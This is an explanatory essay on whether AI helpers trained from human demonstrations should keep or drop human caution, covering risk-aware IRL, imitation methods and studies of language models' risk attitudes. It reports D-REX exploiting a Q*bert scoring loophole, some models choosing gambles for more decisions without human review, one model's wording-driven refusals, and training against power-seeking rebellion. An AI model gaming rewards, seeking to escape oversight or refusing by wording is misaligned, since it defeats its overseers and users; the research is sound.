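### What asking is worth

A helper that can ask the person questions doesn't have to rely on any of these rules alone. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), a robot calculates the value at risk of its current policy from each state, asks what to do where it is highest, and stops once it is below a chosen limit in every state. In a driving simulator, the robot's questions shifted toward rare situations as it received more demonstrations. A filter for sparse noise is most likely to remove a precaution in those situations. *Autonomous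 Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) uses a similar bound to determine when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

Asking what the person would do doesn't help with S and R, though, because they will answer S whether the caution is deliberate or mistaken. The helper needs to find out why they would choose S. With a reliable answer, it can switch to R only when the caution is an error, which gains 1 − q on average. Without one, it gains 1 − 3.94q on average by switching, or nothing by staying with S. A reliable answer therefore raises the average gain per choice by 1 − q or 2.94q, whichever is smaller.

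| q | Best choice without asking | Value of a reliable answer, per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | R | 0.15 |
| 10% | R | 0.29 |
| 25% | R, by a very small margin | 0.74 |
| 50% | S | 0.50 |
| 90% | S | 0.10 |

Asking is most useful near the threshold. If the helper will make the same choice 100 times, a reliable answer there is worth about 75, which would justify a long conversation or a careful experiment.

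Unreliable answers are worth much less. Suppose q is 50% and the person identifies the cause of their own caution correctly 80% of the time. The answer is worth 0.11 per choice instead of 0.50. If they are right only 70% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because even after the person calls the caution a mistake, there is a 30% chance that it is deliberate, and the helper should pick S whatever they say.

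*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward function by asking people to compare courses of action, and proves a limit on the total regret incurred during the correction. The results of finished courses of action are no longer uncertain, so comparing them is like announcing R's result in advance. People's answers could rule out a failure value of −39.4, but they couldn't show whether the caution came from a false belief or a concave utility function.

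### Copying the demonstrator's worst outcomes

Another approach is to make sure the helper's bad outcomes are no worse than the demonstrator's, without finding out why the demonstrator avoids them. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an imitator can closely match a demonstrator's overall behavior and still do much worse in the worst cases. If the two behaviors differ by δ, their average losses in the worst fraction a of cases (the CVaR) can differ by δ/a, or 20δ for the worst 5%. They therefore train the imitator to minimize its average loss while keeping its CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's.

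An earlier method by Santara and colleagues, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), also penalizes the imitator's worst outcomes. But Lacotte and colleagues point out that RAIL compares those outcomes with the demonstrator's average behavior, so it doesn't account for how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

The methods were compared on several simulated control tasks. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while its motor occasionally pushed with the wrong force. The demonstrator was a program trained to avoid bad outcomes.

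| Policy | Average score | Average score in the worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| Lacotte and colleagues | 319 | 208 |

The averages are similar, but the scores in the worst runs differ widely. Lacotte and colleagues found that their method's advantage was statistically significant only when they compared the ten best of the last 100 policies from each training run.

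In the choice between S and R, this approach leads the helper to copy the demonstrator. A demonstrator who picks R 5% of the time gets nothing in 0.5% of their choices, so their worst 5% of results average 7.2. A helper whose worst 5% of results must also average at least 7.2 can pick R at most 5% of the time, whatever the reason for the demonstrator's caution.

The missing explanation becomes a problem when the odds change. If R fails only 2% of the time, the limit allows the helper to pick R 25% of the time. But R is now better under both explanations, averaging 9.8 if failure is worth nothing and about 9.0 if failure is worth −39.4. The helper still picks S three times in four because it has learned how much risk the person took, but not what they were trying to avoid.

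### What robustness costs

A policy that protects deliberate caution also preserves mistaken caution. If S is an error, a helper that stays with it loses 1 on every choice as long as nobody corrects it.

The guarantees also cover only the explanations on the engineer's list. Suppose the person prefers S because they wrongly believe that R fails about half the time. The engineer runs Bayesian IRL with β = 1 and considers only two possible values for failure, 0 and −39.4. After 95 choices of S and five of R, the evidence favors −39.4 by about 10⁴⁶ to 1. The value-at-risk bound for always picking S is zero, although the true loss is 1 per choice. If BROIL maximizes total reward, it picks S at every value of λ, and further demonstrations only increase the odds in favor of the wrong value.

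An engineer can also make the opposite mistake, by being certain that failure is worth 0. The bound for R will then be zero, even if the true loss is 2.94. The 95% confidence in Brown and Niekum's bound accounts for the error from sampling a limited number of reward functions, but not for the chance that the engineer left out the correct explanation of the caution.

Brown and Niekum saw a milder version of this failure when they tested demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. Their bounds were reliable for β above 1 and up to 10, but often too low at β = 50, because the learner treated slips as evidence about the reward. Brown and colleagues also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

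The engineer can reduce the danger by adding false beliefs to the list of candidates. Once the list includes both the mistaken belief about R and the failure value of −39.4, the choices no longer favor either one. q then stays at the engineer's setting until a check or an answer from the person gives a reason to change it.

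## When improving on a cautious human is dangerous

A helper that copies the demonstrator exactly will pick S, the certain 8, 95 times in 100, and will never do better than the demonstrator. But people often want an AI system to drive, invest or plan better than they do. To do so, it has to depart from their behavior somewhere, and it could easily drop their caution.

### What an error model throws out

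Paul Christiano argues in an Arbital essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that predicting people more accurately can't make an AI better than they are. A perfect model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". The improvement has to come from the AI's model of human mistakes, because that model determines which parts of people's behavior the AI throws out.

Christiano isolates the difficulty by supposing that an engineer has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The engineer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that every reward function is consistent with such a table. Engineers normally choose the model that predicts best, but predictive accuracy can't separate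 the good part of a person's decisions from the bad part. Christiano also doubts that describing all human mistakes would be easier than describing all human behavior.

He grants that simple error models have worked in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects trouble with tasks like designing a city or running a company. The driver's four-second gap shows that an error model can go wrong even in ordinary driving.

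For S and R, the gamble that pays 10 nine times in ten, the demonstrator's 100 choices support two opposite improvements:

| Helper's policy | What it treats as mistakes | Average payoff | Failures per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person | Nothing | 8.05 | 5 |
| Always picks S | The choices of R | 8 | 0 |
| Always picks R | The choices of S | 9 | 100 |

Always picking R raises the average payoff by 12% but makes failures 20 times as common. An engineer who ranks the policies by average payoff will choose this policy, and will also judge a helper slightly worse for removing the person's occasional slips into gambling.

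### Why the loss can stay hidden

A failure rate of one in ten is easy to notice. If a policy fails only once in 1,000 trials on average, a test of 1,000 trials has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of containing no failures.

Suppose a new driving policy gains 0.2 points on every ordinary trip, but one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash that loses 1,000 points. The policy loses about 0.8 points per trip on average, yet in 37% of 1,000-trip tests it will have no crashes and appear to gain 0.2. Selecting the best of several candidates makes this mistake more likely. If an engineer tests ten equally bad policies separately and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 99% chance that the chosen policy will have had no crashes in its test.

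Data from cautious people don't help the learner much, because their caution prevented the failures it would need to see. The demonstrator chose R only five times in 100, so there is a 59% chance that R never failed. A learner estimating the odds from those choices alone could easily conclude that R is safe.

Deploying one policy in many cars adds a further problem, because every copy shares the same weaknesses, whereas human drivers have different habits and tend to make their mistakes at different times. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day, which means ten failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, the probability of more than 30 in a day is about one in 12 million. If they all have the same trigger, such as an unusual kind of ice, all 10,000 cars fail together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other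 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and testing a single car can't show which case applies.

### Methods built to beat the demonstrator

Some methods are designed to surpass the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give a higher total reward to the higher-ranked demonstration in each pair, using the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each ranking. A policy trained on that reward can then go further than the best demonstration in whatever ways the good demonstrations differed from the bad ones. In Atari video games, T-REX significantly outperformed its demonstrators, even when some of the rankings were wrong.

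T-REX's effect on caution depends on what the person ranks. If they rank finished results, a cautious person and a bold one would both put 10 above 8 and 8 above nothing. If the learned rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and each pair of results appears equally often, the best fit gives 8 a reward of 0.5. R is then worth 0.9 on average, so the learner picks it for everyone.

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, so Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, developed a version called D-REX that generates its own rankings:

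1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Make the copy act at random some fraction of the time, and record runs at several noise levels.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new policy to maximize it.

D-REX works if the demonstrator does better than someone acting at random and if adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator's behavior makes it perform worse. Measured by average payoff, both assumptions fail for a person who plays safe. Choosing randomly between S and R averages 8.5, more than the demonstrator's 8.05. But D-REX ranks runs by how little noise they contain, not by their payoffs. The least noisy runs contain the most choices of S, so it learns to reward S and picks it every time. T-REX and D-REX can therefore learn opposite preferences from the same person. D-REX keeps this person's caution,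 but it would also keep a consistent mistake.

It's harder to predict what D-REX would do with someone who drives safely but slowly. If random pedal presses mostly make the car fall further behind the one ahead, the noisiest runs will have the longest gaps. The learned reward will then favor short gaps, and the new policy may follow more closely than the driver did. If random presses mostly close the gap, the policy may hang back even further. Either way, the result depends on how the car responds to noise and has little to do with why the driver wanted the gap.

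Brown and colleagues also prove when a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. The guarantee holds if

best possible average − demonstrator's average > d + 2e / (1 − γ),

where the averages use the true reward, e is the largest error in the learned reward of any state, γ is the discount factor, and d measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 already requires the demonstrator to fall short by more than 2. The less a person errs, the more accurate the learned reward has to be.

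A deliberately cautious person leaves very little room for improvement. If failure really is worth −39.4, as in the earlier example, the demonstrator's five choices of R lose only 0.15 per choice on average. A learner that estimates a gain of 0.95 for this person must have the reward wrong.

In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. Its score was 77% higher for a hopping robot and an average of 39% higher across the Atari games, excluding Q*bert. In Q*bert, it scored about 22,500 against a best demonstration of 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This was its greatest success by score alone, but not for someone who wanted the game played as intended.

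D-REX also had better worst-case results than the demonstrators, and in the submarine game Seaquest it learned a large penalty for imminent collisions. Those are good signs, but the demonstrators were partly trained programs with no deliberate safety margins for D-REX to remove. In many of these games, avoiding collisions also helps the score, so the tests don't show what happens when safety lowers it.

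### Do language models keep human risk attitudes?

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared real people's lottery choices in four datasets with the answers ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini gave when simulating those people. Both of these older models were generally more risk-averse than the people, even though RLHF also learns a reward from ranked pairs, which might have led them to lose some human caution. Switching between English and Chinese changed the models' answers.

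Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that newer models are closer to risk-neutral. They had models choose between a certain number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and found the point at which each model switched to the certain amount. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. A risk-neutral model would also switch at 9.5 if it took a certain 10 tokens over the gamble, which is worth 10 on average.

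Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change. In most of the model families that Mikaelson and colleagues compared, the older models usually calculated the average too, but then let details of the situation override it. Among the OpenAI models' answers that chose the higher average in these scenarios, the share that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

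The models also differ in how they choose for someone else. The table shows the point at which each of five models switched to the certain amount, so a lower number means more caution.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
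| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

A model that ignores who benefits will take the same risks with a cautious person's money as with its own tokens. But the right-hand columns of this table don't show what any particular person wants, and a fixed extra margin for humans will be too large for some people and too small for others.

Caution also grew with the stakes. In place of an even gamble averaging $10, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a guaranteed amount about 5% below the average. When the average was $10 million, they would accept about 15% below it. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from 0% to about 8%. This resembles the pattern Holt and Laury found in people, so a trial with small sums is a poor guide to how a model will handle someone's life savings.

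In one scenario, models chose how many decisions they could make without human review. They could take a guaranteed number out of every 100, or a gamble that gave them either 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averages 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, explaining that oversight catches its errors. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but the difference in behavior matters for safety regardless.

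Mikaelson and colleagues found a different problem in Claude Opus 5.5, which refused many of the questions. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option did. These refusals seem to be reactions to wording, though they look like caution in a summary table. The study used only gambles with even odds, so it can't show how any model treats a one-in-1,000 disaster.

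A model's cautious choice, like a person's, may come from misreading the danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this error from deliberate caution. They had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone, prioritize patients and manage investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared how boldly participants acted at the same rating. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest drone pilot and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

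Sun and colleagues also report that the models cluster in a narrow band of the human range, and suggest that alignment training averages out the variety found among people. Six models are too few to establish this, because six people picked at random from a bell-shaped distribution would typically span only about half the range of 100 people. Also, a danger rating of 60 from a model may not mean the same thing as a 60 from a person.

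None of these studies isolates the effect of human feedback on risk attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) comes closest, by comparing models from different stages of training. Instruction-tuned models fitted standard utility functions better than raw models or those that had also gone through RLHF, whose choices were often more complex or inconsistent.

Developers can change these attitudes on purpose. The same paper found that further training reliably moved models toward a chosen utility function, while instructions in the prompt did not. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) trained models to match four types of person without lowering the models' scores on a general knowledge test, though some of the fitted parameters moved by only about 1%.

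In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made models cautious for a different reason. A misaligned AI that cares only about its average resources might rebel for a small chance of an enormous gain. A risk-averse one would settle for a modest, reliable payment, so people could afford a deal with it. The researchers wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to act as if such a description were always in the prompt.

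All four models easily followed the description when it was in the prompt, unlike the models in the 2025 study. Training the description into the models worked much better for the two Gemma models than for the two Qwen models. It also had side effects. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. When the researchers removed the fixed list of options, in every calibration test the larger Gemma model turned down gambles it should have taken.

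The target attitude in this work isn't typical of humans. Dhoot and colleagues used the utility function −exp(−0.01x), with x in dollars. An agent with that function values R at $8.95, so it prefers R to a certain $8. If every payoff were 100 times as large, it would value R at only about $230, so it would take a certain $800 instead. This attitude may be useful for limiting what an AI will risk to gain power, but it doesn't help determine how the AI should invest a user's savings.

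### When caution is the costly mistake

Copying caution can also do harm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of retirement savings, where someone who makes the safe choice for every investment will very likely end up with much less than someone who includes riskier ones. At a steady 3% a year, $10,000 grows to about $24,000 in 30 years, and at 6% to about $57,000. Real returns vary, but a saver who fears each year's fluctuations may be giving up the comfortable retirement that the caution was meant to protect.

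An AI that acts for many people can also spread risks in a way one person cannot. Suppose a helper takes R once for each of 1,000 people who have agreed to share the results. If the gambles are independent, the helper can promise each person 8.5, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the pool falls short. Even someone with a strongly concave utility function should prefer that to a certain 8.

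Pooling works only for losses that people can share. If someone also loses their job with each failure, the pool can pay compensation but can't restore the job. If all 1,000 gambles depend on the same event, there is a 10% chance that the pool is empty.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) makes a similar case for safety decisions. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many people would stay in the lane to rule out two deaths, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a manufacturer that programs cars for 100,000 such situations should expect 300 deaths if the cars always stay and 200 if they always change lanes. If they always change lanes, the chance of more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7%.

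The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the risky option is on average. In another of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 independent rescues, the gamble is almost certain to save more people. If the chance of saving three is only 34%, the gamble still has the higher average, but it has a 46% chance of saving fewer people over 100 rescues. That chance falls to 1% after about 27,000 rescues.

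Thoma assumes that the situations are independent. Cars that share software may break this assumption, since one mistaken estimate of the risk of changing lanes would affect all 100,000 decisions.

### Whose risk attitude should the AI follow?

Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the AI is acting for. An AI acting for an individual user should be able to share that person's caution, but one acting for a designer or regulator who controls many decisions at once should be risk-neutral in each, because the total outcome is almost certain to be better. The usual practice of programming AI systems to maximize an average therefore implicitly adopts the designer's perspective.

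Thoma finds serious arguments for each view. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users choose their own settings. It also seems unfair to blame a driver for a decision that makes sense only as part of a policy for 100,000 cars. On the other hand, designers do make that decision for all the cars, and can't easily ignore 100 extra deaths. Whether a particular car ends up in such a situation is also partly luck, which is a reason not to hold its owner responsible. Thoma argues that designers have to choose a view before they can describe the decision they are making, but doesn't pick one for every case.

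In a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user, as a personal assistant does when arranging meetings, and should reproduce the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes, so its developers can set or limit how much risk it takes.

Part of the disagreement is about why a risk attitude matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly bets a cautious client's savings on a long shot and wins. The client has lost nothing if they care only about the money, but has lost something, despite being richer, if they also care about not having their savings put at risk. The same question of whether anything was lost arises for the driver whose AI halves the following distance and never crashes.

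The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes. In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble is its worst payoff plus r(p) times the possible improvement, where r(p) is a function of the chance p of getting that improvement. For R, that is 0 + r(0.9) × 10. A person with r(p) = p² values R at 8.1 and picks it over S, while one with r(p) = p³ values it at 7.3 and picks S. Both know the odds and value each payoff the same way, and neither has made a mistake.

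Buchak also proposes that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. A helper that follows this rule will pick S for a stranger. The rule is a sensible default, but it covers attitudes to risk and gives no reason to preserve a false belief about the odds. Someone also has to decide which attitudes are reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this standard excludes some bold attitudes too, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit.

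Deferring to users also requires knowing what they want. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's actual behavior is better evidence of their risk attitudes than hypothetical choices are, and that general self-reports are more reliable than choices between lotteries. They suggest that sorting users into a few preset risk classes may work better than fitting a detailed model to each person, because both actual behavior and self-reports are coarse evidence.

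Who bears the risk seems to matter more than whether the AI is a proxy or a tool. If a system manages one person's savings, following that person's attitude to risk does little harm to other people. On a public road, much of the danger falls on pedestrians and other drivers who did not choose the car's settings, so regulators have a stronger case for setting limits.

### When departing from caution is defensible

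A helper is most justified in dropping a precaution when it knows why the person took it. If the driver shortens the gap from four seconds to three after seeing how often cars brake hard, the helper can do the same. If the cause is still uncertain, the helper should drop the precaution only if the chance that it was deliberate is low enough, below about 25% in the earlier example.

The outcome should also be reversible. A helper that takes R once and gets nothing has cost the person 8, which they may be able to earn back, and it can return to S the next day, but nobody can undo a fatal crash. Starting with small stakes helps keep early mistakes reversible, but the engineer has to repeat the checks as the stakes rise, because people and language models both change their behavior when more money is involved.

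Consent can justify some irreversible risks, as it does in surgery, provided that people know what they are agreeing to. The demonstrator needs to know that the helper will raise failures from 5 to 100 per 1,000 choices, not just that it will raise their average payoff from 8.05 to 9. The consent has to come from the people who would be harmed by those failures, or from a public body that can legitimately decide for them when asking everyone is impossible.

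Finally, the tests have to count rare failures separately from the average score. An engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. Trials that share the same weather or software fault provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Testing the dangerous situations directly is usually faster. If cars ahead brake hard on one trip in 1,000, a simulator that makes them do so on every trip will produce about as many emergencies in 1,000 trips as a million ordinary trips would.
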